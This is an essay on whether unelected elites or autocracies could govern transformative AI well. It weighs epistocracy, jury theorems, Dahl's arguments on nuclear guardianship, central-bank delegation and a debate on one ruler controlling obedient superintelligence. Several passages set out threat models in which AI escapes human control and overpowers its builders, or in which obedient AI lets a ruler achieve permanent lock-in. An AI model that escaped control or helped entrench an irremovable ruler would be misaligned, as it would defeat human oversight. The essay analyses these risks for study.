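# Could an elite-led or authoritarian state govern transformative AI well?

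## What the question asks and what governing AI well would mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some writers argue that a small, capable ruling group that never faces an election could steer it for everyone's benefit, and do so better than a democracy. Others answer that unaccountable rulers have too little reason to serve the public and too little reliable information, and that AI might make a bad ruler impossible to remove. They disagree partly about facts and partly about words, since "elite", "authoritarian" and "governing well" each have several meanings.

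### The main terms

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is broader than "superintelligence", which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because a very large workforce of merely competent AI systems might also transform an economy. Many readers underestimated the size of the change, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution moved those measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. According to *The Transformative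 Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), mass surveillance with present-day AI could irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments suppress dissent and still fall far short of an industrial revolution.

An autocracy is a state whose leaders cannot lose office through free and fair elections. The standard count comes from the V-Dem Institute, which asks about 4,200 scholars and country experts to rate political systems. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. Most of these autocracies hold elections. The analysis site Re: Russia, using the same data, counts 57 electoral autocracies with 3.8 billion people, where several parties compete on terms too unequal to count as democratic, and 35 closed autocracies with 2.3 billion. "Authoritarian"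 is a broader term. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) uses it for both a type of regime and a set of practices, such as pre-emptive intimidation of critics, that can occur under any regime.

"Elite-led rule" is an even looser term. It means that a small group makes the important decisions, whether it gained power through examinations, party careers, family, money or a coup. This is common within democracies too.

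Accountability is the power of others to demand reasons from a ruler and to remove or punish the ruler for bad performance. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament or a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some of these steps can happen without the others. A president who takes questions on television for four hours every year has explained himself, but he faces no consequences if nobody watching can dismiss him. Sania and colleagues call accountability procedures that lack real enforcement "symbolic safeguards".

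### Experts, elections and checks

People debating elite rule often fail to distinguish between rule by experts, rule without elections and rule without any check. A government can have any one of these without the others.

Rule by experts concerns who gets power, and political philosophers describe several versions of it. Epistocracy gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable, perhaps through extra votes, so it can keep elections. Political meritocracy selects leaders by examination, track record and promotion instead of popular election. Guardianship goes furthest by giving power to a minority chosen for its knowledge and virtue, which does not answer to the people it rules.

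A state can have checks on its rulers, meaning that someone can replace them, without holding elections that let the public do so. Unelected leaders usually depend on a selectorate, the insiders who keep them in power and could remove them, such as generals, senior party members or a royal family. Conversely, an elected leader may face a weak legislature and timid courts. Nord and colleagues found that pattern in the United States in 2025. Their measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest point in over a century, while the electoral parts of American democracy stayed stable. They no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, a category that requires working checks on the executive as well as fair elections.

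The table places five kinds of ruling body on the three scales. The entries describe typical cases, and real ones vary a good deal.

| Ruling body | Selection for expertise | Removal by voters | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-party state with collective leadership | Fairly strong, through long careers and promotion, though loyalty counts too | None | Senior colleagues can block or remove the leader; outsiders cannot |
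| Personal dictatorship | Weak, because loyalty usually matters more than skill | None | Little besides the risk of a coup, a revolt or foreign pressure |
| Dominant-party state with elections | Varies; strong in Singapore | Possible in law, unlikely in practice | Courts, opposition members and press, with varying independence; fear of losing votes |
| Central bank | Strong, within a narrow field | Indirect, through the politicians who appoint its governors | The legislature can question the governors and rewrite the bank's mandate |
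| AI company controlled by its founders | Strong in technology, untested in government | None; other shareholders cannot outvote the founders | Regulators, courts, staff who can leave and customers who can go elsewhere |

Unelected experts set interest rates in most democracies, and few people call this tyranny. But a central bank does one job, under a law that an elected legislature can change. Admirers of expert rule like to compare whole governments to central banks, but the comparison is only partly fair because no one has similar authority over a sovereign government. A founder-controlled company falls between the two. Almost all the checks on it come from outside, so they hold only while the state remains stronger than the company.

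The difference between the top two rows also matters for interpreting evidence. A one-party state can slide from collective leadership into personal dictatorship as the leader gains control over his colleagues' careers, with no change in the column on voters. A study that sorts countries only by whether they hold free elections would group the two together, and its averages could hide most of what a citizen would care about.

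### Four standards

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect advanced AI to confront governments with "grand challenges", including new weapons, seizures of power by whoever controls the AI, and the division of enormous new wealth. These challenges give us reason to judge how well a government governs AI by whether it prevents catastrophe, shares the benefits widely, respects people's rights, and notices and corrects its mistakes.

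Catastrophe could come from misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen, or from AI systems that escape human control and overpower the people who built them. Sharing is a separate standard because the gains might be very large, and AI that can do most work would produce them whether or not its owners passed any on. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine much longer healthy lives and enough material abundance to give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. Rights include familiar ones, such as free speech, a fair trial and freedom from constant surveillance. MacAskill and Moorhouse add the possible rights of digital beings, an issue with which no government has much experience.

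Mistakes become harder to correct as events speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They ask the reader to imagine 1925 to 2025 running ten times faster. The Manhattan Project then takes three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. They worry that human thought and institutional timetables would not speed up to match, so governments would have about a tenth of the usual time for each decision. Societies have mostly learned to govern new technologies by trial and error over decades, and that method would be too slow.

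A government could meet one of these standards and fail another, because the measures that serve them often conflict. Secrecy helps keep dangerous knowledge from terrorists, but it also keeps outside scientists from spotting errors in the official safety plan. Close monitoring of laboratories and computers might stop an engineered plague but reduce privacy. Rich oil monarchies have for decades paid for their citizens' housing and health care while jailing critics. A democracy might protect speech well but pass its first serious AI law only after an accident. Preventing catastrophe also conflicts with sharing AI. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, points to Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic trained for software work and that turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic reportedly did not release it widely.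 Davidson's argument implies that such caution may be right each time and still leave a very powerful technology in the hands of a few hundred or a few thousand people.

The type of regime also doesn't settle how a government will score. Sania and colleagues examined six AI systems used for surveillance, policing and targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as gaps in regulation and human overseers who do not actually oversee the systems. The combinations varied, but the researchers had expected a sharp difference between regimes. The cases show that elections alone do not prevent the problem. They cannot show how common it is in each type of state, because there are only six of them, picked partly because public documents in English describe them.

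There is no common unit for adding up the four standards. Someone who expects AI to escape control within a few years will give prevention nearly all the weight and may accept considerable repression to get it. The ability to correct mistakes may deserve extra weight, because a government that has it can repair its failures on sharing and on rights. But that ability does not replace prevention, because no government can repair an extinction.

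### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI is improving fast enough that governments may have to act before anyone has settled these arguments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures, from November 2026. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI also speeds up AI development. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024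 and most of 2025, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Legislatures move more slowly. Davidson told Gultasli that the US Congress is often gridlocked and that European consultation takes many months if not years. He gives about even odds of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI systems building better ones, within five years. Davidson thinks it would be extremely dangerous to respond by handing authority to a trusted leader who can act quickly. He would rather build AI into democratic institutions so that they can gather information and negotiate faster. Defenders of elite rule share the worry about speed but reach the opposite conclusion.

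METR's figures need careful interpretation because its tasks are mostly self-contained technical work, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that real jobs are messier. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer than the tasks that models managed in real work at the two companies. The estimated rate of improvement seems more reliable than the estimated level of ability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty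 in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Since governing consists largely of judgement, AI might transform weapons and research some time before it helps a cabinet much, which would be unfortunate for a government of any type.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No state has governed transformative AI, so we can't compare the records of democracies and autocracies. The available evidence comes from cases that are similar only in some respects. A formal model of dictatorship depends on assumptions about what the ruler wants and who can remove him. Experiments on power usually give volunteers control over small sums for an hour or so. Cross-country statistics compare growth or child deaths under governments that relied entirely on human labour. Singapore is a single city-state that depends on trade. Today's AI laws cover systems weaker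 than transformative AI. The makers of the first atomic bombs were a closed elite controlling a dangerous technology, but they needed uranium and huge factories, whereas a company can improve its algorithms with no outward sign.

Obedient AI, which reliably does what its controller intends whatever the controller's values are, could undermine several of these comparisons. Every past ruler has needed people to carry out orders. As Davidson notes, soldiers can refuse an illegal command, and officials who doubt an order can question it or carry it out slowly. A ruler with enough obedient AI might no longer need the officials or the selectorate. A finding that dictators behave tolerably when surrounded by strong colleagues would then be weak evidence about a ruler who can do without colleagues. The outcome might be lock-in, in which a ruler, a group or a set of values can no longer be displaced.

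Historical comparisons may also understate how well an elite would govern with AI. Autocrats have often governed badly because frightened subordinates hid bad news, as Chinese officials did when they inflated grain figures during the famine of 1959 to 1961. An AI adviser with access to the raw data might report the truth. Past evidence about what rulers want probably applies better to rulers with AI than past evidence about what they can know or do, because AI changes their tools more directly than their motives.

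## The philosophical case for rule by a capable few, and the replies

Philosophers have argued for some 2,400 years that the people best able to govern should do so without first winning everyone else's vote. They disagree about who those people are, but most versions of the argument take the same steps:

1. Some public questions have better and worse answers.
2. A minority can find the better answers more reliably than everyone else can.
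3. Someone can identify that minority.
4. Once in power, the minority will act for the public.
5. So the minority should rule.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses a similar list in *Estlund on Epistocracy*. He reports that many democrats reject one of the first two steps. Some treat political questions as matters of personal preference, and others hold that ordinary people know the answers as well as anyone. Both replies are hard to believe when the question is whether a reactor design is safe, so the more interesting objections are to the later steps.

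### Who has made the argument

In *The Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship. The captain is strong but rather deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to steer, and they are ready to kill anyone who says steering can be taught. A true pilot has to study the seasons, the sky and the winds, but this crew would dismiss him as a star-gazer. The story makes it plausible that government is a skill and that few people have it. It doesn't show who should choose the destination, which on a real ship is up to the owner or the passengers. Plato thought philosophers would also know the right destination, because they understand what is good as well as how to get it.

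Plato was less confident that the guardians would stay honest. He wrote that gifted people who grow up badly become the worst of all. Earlier in the *Republic*, he forbids the guardians to own land, houses or money, because with property they would become "enemies and tyrants instead of allies". He doesn't explain who would enforce the ban once the guardians controlled the soldiers.

Modern epistocrats ask for much less. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that everyone should vote but that educated people should have extra votes. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) imagines one jury that ignores the trial, another that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third whose Christian members convict a man for being a Muslim. Enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant was guilty. Brennan concludes that people have a right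 not to be deprived of life, liberty or property through incompetent decisions. He applies this "competence principle" to elections because voters also impose serious decisions on people who cannot opt out, and he would restrict the vote to citizens who can demonstrate competence. Millions of people might pass the test, and they could still dismiss a government, so Brennan's argument doesn't lead to rule by a small group that nobody can remove.

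Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who spent much of his career at Chinese universities, defends elections in villages and political meritocracy at the top in *The China Model* (2015). Leaders would first spend decades in lower posts, proving themselves to colleagues who know their character. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, regards this model as a serious practical challenge to democracy. Its admirers can accept that voting has value in itself and still promise faster growth or a cleaner environment.

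In the 1970s several writers thought ecological danger made the case urgent. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), expected that only governments able to command strong obedience could impose the sacrifices that population growth and environmental limits would require. William Ophuls, in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), used Plato's image of the ship to argue that the more a society's situation resembles a dangerous voyage, the stronger the reason to leave command to the few who can sail. Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), argued that when a technology might end humanity, policy should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. He thought a well-informed and well-meaning tyranny might do this better than a democracy, because people not yet born have no vote. But he doubted that communism would produce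 such a tyranny, because it had its own faith in industry.

These writers made the argument more urgent but did not show that real autocrats would use their power this way. When Heilbroner published his book, the US Congress had already passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972, while Soviet planners were draining the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. Climate change fits Jonas's argument better, since much of the harm falls on foreigners and future generations, who cannot vote out the governments responsible.

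### Whether a few judge better than many

Even if an elite is wiser than everyone outside it, a larger group that includes the elite might do better. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), takes this point from Aristotle. The best student in a class would score higher on a test by working with the next best few than by working alone, even though adding them lowers the group's average ability. So we should compare the elite with larger groups that include it. Aristotle allowed an exception for someone so superior that consulting others would not help.

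Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large, inclusive groups tend to make better decisions than small groups of experts. She relies partly on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that three people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that each judges independently. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any member alone. With 101 such people, it is right about 98% of the time.

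This result depends on the group's members judging independently. The table gives the chance that a majority is right for three groups under different assumptions. The "shared source", such as a television channel or an official briefing, is assumed to be exactly as reliable as one member of the group.

| Group | Members judge independently | All follow a shared source half the time | All always follow a shared source |
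|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experts, each right 80% of the time | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| 1,001 voters, each right 55% of the time | 99.9% | 77% | 55% |
| 1,001 voters, each right 45% of the time | 0.1% | 23% | 45% |

Independent voters who are each barely more accurate than a coin toss together beat the experts easily, but they do worse than the experts if they get their opinions from the same source half the time. If each voter is slightly less accurate than a coin toss, adding more voters makes the result worse, which is why critics such as the economist Bryan Caplan stress errors that most voters share. But experts copy each other too, so five ministers who rose through one party and read the same briefings may judge little better than one.

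We also can't assume that real voters do better than a coin flip. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that, before we have any evidence about the voters, majority rule almost surely does not become reliable as the electorate grows. Evidence of competence could change this, and so could weighted votes. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) gives the best possible weights for independent voters, which Nitzan and Paroush derived in 1982. A voter who is right with probability *p* should have a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An expert who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, about seven times the 0.20 given to a voter who is right 55% of the time. But 35 of these ordinary voters, if they agree, should still outvote five experts. Under these assumptions it is a mistake to exclude anyone who does better than a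 coin flip, which supports Mill's proposal to give some voters extra votes more than Plato's proposal to let only guardians rule.

Landemore relies more heavily on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Álvaro Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates it with four possible solutions to a problem, *a* to *d*, from worst to best. The ablest solver can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. A weaker colleague can only get from *b* to *c*. Starting at *a*, two copies of the ablest solver will stop at *b*, but the ablest solver and the weaker colleague will reach *d* together. A third solver, who can only get from *a* to *b*, differs from the ablest one but adds nothing to the team. The ablest solver needs a colleague with the missing skill, and Romaniega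 concludes that the theorem, properly applied, would support a kind of epistocracy. He also points out that the theorem assumes a great deal: everyone ranks the outcomes identically, nobody ever makes matters worse, and somebody can see an improvement to every imperfect solution. Under these assumptions the theorem's random group, unlike a real parliament, always arrives unanimously at the best answer.

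Landemore also has a practical argument that doesn't need the theorem. Nobody knows which skills the next problem will require, so including many people is an easy way to make it more likely that someone has them. That seems right, but it only supports listening widely. As Estlund notes, a ruling elite could hear everyone out and then vote among its own members. It might keep most of the benefit of listening if it tolerated its critics, but would lose it by jailing them. Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, makes the more general complaint that defenders of the wisdom of crowds have relied on analogies and formal results, while their critics draw on extensive data about what voters don't know.

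### Dahl on nuclear weapons

The jury theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, argued that the gravest decisions about technology are only partly of this kind. In a 1953 essay quoted in *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), on the website Arms Control Wonk, he had already written that atomic energy presented choices that "defy wide popular understanding and control", with or without official secrecy. His book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* followed in 1985, and he condensed its argument in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile under military rule.

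Dahl chose nuclear weapons because they make the best case for guardians. Few subjects are as technical, and none had such consequences for so many people. Yet the main decisions depended on moral questions. Leaders had to decide whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, and whether it was permissible to threaten one to prevent one. They also had to decide when, if ever, to use the weapons, against which targets, and whether surrender would at some point be better than fighting on. Physicists and generals had no special training in such matters. Dahl suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense, since people who plan for the deaths of millions have good reason to avoid thinking about it.

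Dahl denied that decisions can be neatly divided into a technical part for experts and a moral part for someone else, because decisions about risk combine the two. He imagined a choice between two strategies. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly everyone in the United States dies. The second makes war much more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Experts can help estimate the probabilities, though in practice only vaguely. Someone must still decide how bad each outcome would be and whether to aim for the best result or avoid the worst, and experts have no correct answer to those questions.

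Experts also don't handle risk more consistently than other people. Dahl cites a problem by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option, but when the same options are described by deaths instead of lives saved, most prefer the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

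Much of this applies to AI. A researcher may know better than anyone how likely a new system is to escape control, but it doesn't follow that the researcher should decide how much of that risk the rest of us must accept in return for faster cures.

A defender of guardianship could reply that American weapons planners were never true guardians, and that a state should train people in ethics as well as engineering. Dahl thought this hopeless, because learning one subject deeply now takes so long that it leaves people ignorant of most others, and no single science covers everything a ruler needs to know. Anyone who claimed to have such a science could test the claim by writing policies for a dozen fields and having specialists in each grade them. Technical plans also depend on unstated hunches about how the world works. When the Pentagon put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union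 did the same, as many critics had predicted from common sense. In 1982 the North American air defence command's warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply. The officer in charge of the president's launch-code briefcase wrote that, to his knowledge, no president had kept up with changes to its contents.

These stories show that experts blunder, but not that the public would have done better. Ordinary citizens knew nothing about the power supply, and some of the best-known critics of multiple warheads were scientists. The stories better support letting outsiders inspect and criticise than letting the public vote on missile design. Dahl's more general doubts about expert judgement are also dated. He relied on a 1980 survey that found expertise did little to improve forecasts, but Philip Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified people who consistently predict political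 events better than others, at least over months.

The claim about moral judgement has held up better. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that governing takes virtues and abilities that some people inevitably have more of than others. This is surely true of individuals, but it doesn't refute Dahl's argument, which requires only that technical skill is no evidence of moral skill. Anyone who wants moral experts in charge would therefore need another way to identify them.

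### Identifying the capable, and their right to rule

Finding the capable few is difficult because people who lack a skill are often poor judges of who has it. According to *Authority and Expertise*, a citizen gains from obeying experts only if reliably following their instructions is easier than working out the issue alone. In a divided society, citizens also have reason to trust different experts. An economist whom one person trusts may seem like an ideologue to another, so no expert has authority over everybody.

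Formal education looks like a fair proxy for wisdom, and Estlund grants that a better-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely. But he denies that its educated members should therefore have more votes, since they may share other traits that cancel the benefit. In many countries, educated people have been disproportionately rich, white and male, and the literacy tests of the American South shut out poor black citizens whose experience the electorate badly needed. Landa and Pevnick (2019) call this the "demographic objection" to epistocracy.

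One could correct for the demographic bias of an educated electorate by choosing its members in the right proportions of race, class and sex. Brennan proposes a more ingenious remedy in *Against Democracy* (2016). Everyone votes, takes a short test of political knowledge and gives some personal details. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if it had passed the test, so no group is left out. But Estlund's earlier argument applies to any such correction, because it can only cover traits that someone thought to record. In his deliberately silly example, educated people turn out, for complicated reasons, to be more sexually frustrated than others and therefore govern like puritans. Given the history of privileged electorates, a citizen who suspects some unknown bias is not being unreasonable, and Estlund holds that political power must be justifiable to all reasonable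 citizens.

Mulligan replies that this standard would rule out democracy and every other plausible system as well, since someone can reasonably suspect a hidden flaw in anything. He has a point, but suspicion matters less when people can act on it. Voters give a few hundred legislators far more power than anyone else has, and can take it back if they chose badly. Estlund himself doesn't object to elected legislators having this extra power, and Landa and Pevnick argue that representative government is itself a defensible form of epistocracy.

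Even if we could identify the wise with certainty, Estlund would still ask why they should rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with Caplan, he wrote, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we would have to settle whether Catholicism is true to know whether Catholics may govern everyone else, or Catholics could settle the question themselves if they were strong enough.

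Brennan replies, in a passage Caplan quotes with approval in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, that he never argued that expertise gives anyone authority. He holds only that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others, just as a drunk surgeon loses the right to operate without anyone else gaining it. He accepts that a restricted electorate seems to fail Estlund's test of general acceptability and would therefore be somewhat unjust, but he thinks universal suffrage is more unjust. This is a good defence of a modest reform, but it doesn't support rule by an unelected group. The competence principle applies to every decision, so careless guardians violate it as much as careless voters do, and a ruler whom nobody can remove can go on violating it.

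Bell argues that long careers reveal ability better than election campaigns do, and that colleagues see through a charming fraud sooner than voters do. He admits that meritocracies suffer from corruption and can become a closed caste, and that some citizens may never accept the leaders' right to rule. To address this last problem, he suggests a referendum in which the people could endorse the system. This concession is surprising because a public fit to judge the whole constitution should also be fit to judge some of the people who run it. A referendum that is never repeated would also bind people who were too young to vote in it.

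### Delegation, surrender and central banks

The remaining premise is that the capable few will act for the public. Dahl doubted this, though he didn't think experts were unusually wicked. He agreed with Lord Acton that power tends to corrupt, and with Mill that people are safe from harm by others only so far as they can protect themselves. In his view, twentieth-century authoritarian rulers who called themselves guardians of the common good were corrupted by power, received distorted information from frightened subordinates, and never found a satisfactory way to choose good successors or dismiss bad leaders.

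Officials in democracies also hold great power and abuse it, but Dahl insisted that this is a different problem from guardianship. Citizens who delegate power can change the terms or take it back, whereas under guardianship they have given up control permanently and their only remedy is revolution. In passages quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Dahl also described a case in between. People may understand so little about a subject that they cannot tell on what terms it would be safe to delegate. They have then lost control even though elections continue, and "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". Dahl believed that this had happened to Americans with nuclear weapons. According to Schaefer (1986), in a review of *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, his remedy was to use modern technology to spread clear information to the whole population. Foreign Policy In Focus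 calls such ideas "tweaking" and would rather abolish the weapons.

Forty years later, van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) asked how much of this surrender the technology required. Missiles arrive within minutes, so a leader who wants to retaliate before they land cannot consult a parliament. The decision to strike first is much less urgent. The US government estimated in 1985 that a Soviet attack on Europe would have left it two or three days to decide. Much of the secrecy and concentration of power therefore came from choices about strategy. Van Buuren still concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, because nobody can reverse a launch and most of the people it would kill have no vote in the country responsible. But governments could make nuclear policy considerably more democratic than they have. It would be sensible to ask, likewise, which decisions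 about AI a few people must make within minutes and which they merely prefer to make alone.

Central banks show how much power elected governments can delegate to experts and still be able to take back. The Bank of England Act of 1998 lets a committee of nine, mostly economists, set interest rates without asking ministers. The government chooses the goal, currently inflation of 2% a year. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter. Ministers can override the committee in an extreme emergency if Parliament agrees, and Parliament can repeal the arrangement by an ordinary vote. When inflation passed 11% in October 2022, the governor wrote the required letters and answered hostile questions from legislators, who then left the Bank's powers unchanged. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that member states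 can only amend unanimously, so its powers are much harder to take back and the arrangement is closer to a permanent transfer.

Monetary policy is an easy case for rule by experts because its results arrive within a few years, in figures that outsiders can check. It is not purely technical, though, since higher interest rates put some people out of work to protect the savings of others. Ryan, in *"Technocracy," democracy ... and corruption and trust*, examines Bruce Gilley's proposal to divide policies between experts and voters according to their objective features. Gilley would leave monetary policy to experts and have voters decide uncertain questions with very high stakes. Heilbroner and Ophuls wanted experts to handle the greatest dangers. Dahl's analysis supports Gilley here, because moral judgement matters most when the stakes are high and the outcome is uncertain.

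A democracy that can delegate like this can get most of the benefits of expertise without guardians. An elected government can hire the same scientists, give them long terms and let them act quickly. The guardians' remaining advantage is that the public cannot interfere with their decisions. This might matter a lot if safety requires sacrifices for thirty years and voters lose patience after five. A democracy can partly limit public interference through supermajority rules or treaties, as the members of the euro area have, but a sufficiently determined public can undo these too.

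So guardianship and delegation produce different results only when the public wants its power back and the rulers refuse. Sometimes the public will be wrong, because it is panicking or tired of paying, and sometimes the rulers will have failed or started to serve themselves. Dahl thought prudence settled the question in democracy's favor, since a bad democracy is a misfortune and a bad autocracy is an abomination. Jonas could reply that an impatient democracy might let humanity die out, which is worse than either. Which of them is right depends on how often each kind of conflict would occur and how much damage it would do. That depends largely on how rulers behave when nobody outside their circle can dismiss them.

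## The case for letting a few people control superintelligent AI

In August 2026 two writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI, published a debate about what would happen if superintelligence obeyed one person. Seth Herd argued that a ruler whose power was completely secure would probably treat everyone well. His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, expected such a ruler to abuse his subjects or discard them. They had exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising their statements in response to each other over some ten rounds.

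Both of them would rather that nobody built superintelligence yet, or that its builders gave it human moral values rather than make it obey an owner. They argued about the second-best outcome because Herd thinks the first very powerful systems will probably be obedient, and that one person or a small group will probably control them. Plato and Bell wanted to find unusually good people and put them in charge. Herd's argument is bolder because he thinks it works for a fairly ordinary ruler.

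### Why wide access might be unstable

Herd (2026) compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) to a weapon in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the longer version of his statement. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but an AI that can invent new weapons and build better AI is "more like a gun that can turn into a nuke". If many people had one, defenders would have to stop every kind of attack, from tailored viruses to home-made nuclear bombs, while an attacker would need to succeed only once. Herd fears that whoever struck first would win, and that the most vicious people would therefore prevail.

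The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already worked out this premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so only nine states have them. Bostrom's main example imagines that anyone could set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The discoverer couldn't explain the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret, and if one country banned the research, scientists elsewhere would make the same discovery anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities, and the police execute people for possessing glass.

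Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups within their borders, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

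Even a few such people matter when many people hold a weapon of this kind. If a million people hold one, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If each person were ten times less likely to use it, the chance would still be almost 10% a year.

Bostrom's argument supports less than Herd needs. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he notes that protective technology can later remove a vulnerability. The general remedy he describes is constant worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance, either of which an elected government could in principle run. He also lists narrower measures, such as governments leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting every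 laboratory own a machine for it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

Herd thinks surveillance would defeat the purpose of sharing AI widely, because whoever ran the surveillance would hold ultimate power. He raises a similar objection to giving the public weaker AI while a stronger system prevents disasters, since the owner of the stronger system could also crush any opposition. But he allows that encryption and publicly verifiable AI monitors might let many parties share the surveillance.

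Herd also favours narrow control because AI could escape human control by accident. In a footnote, he writes that he would be undecided between wide and narrow control if such an escape were impossible. Each additional builder adds another chance of that accident. This is a good reason to limit the number of organisations that build superintelligence, but it applies equally to organisations that answer to voters.

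### What a ruler with nothing to fear might want

According to Herd, past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. Many kings risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they lost the throne. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber, and Russian nobles kept their serfs because freeing them would have impoverished the nobility. Herd's example of ignorance is a regional party chief in Ryazan who promised the Soviet leader Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. The chief slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd estimates that famines from bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did.

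A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not need to fear rebellion or use forced labour, and could learn the truth by asking the AI. He could also make every subject richer than a king at almost no cost to himself. Herd points out that people give little to strangers but rarely nothing, and a tiny share of the ruler's enormous fortune would be enough to make everyone rich. This step assumes only that the ruler has mild goodwill.

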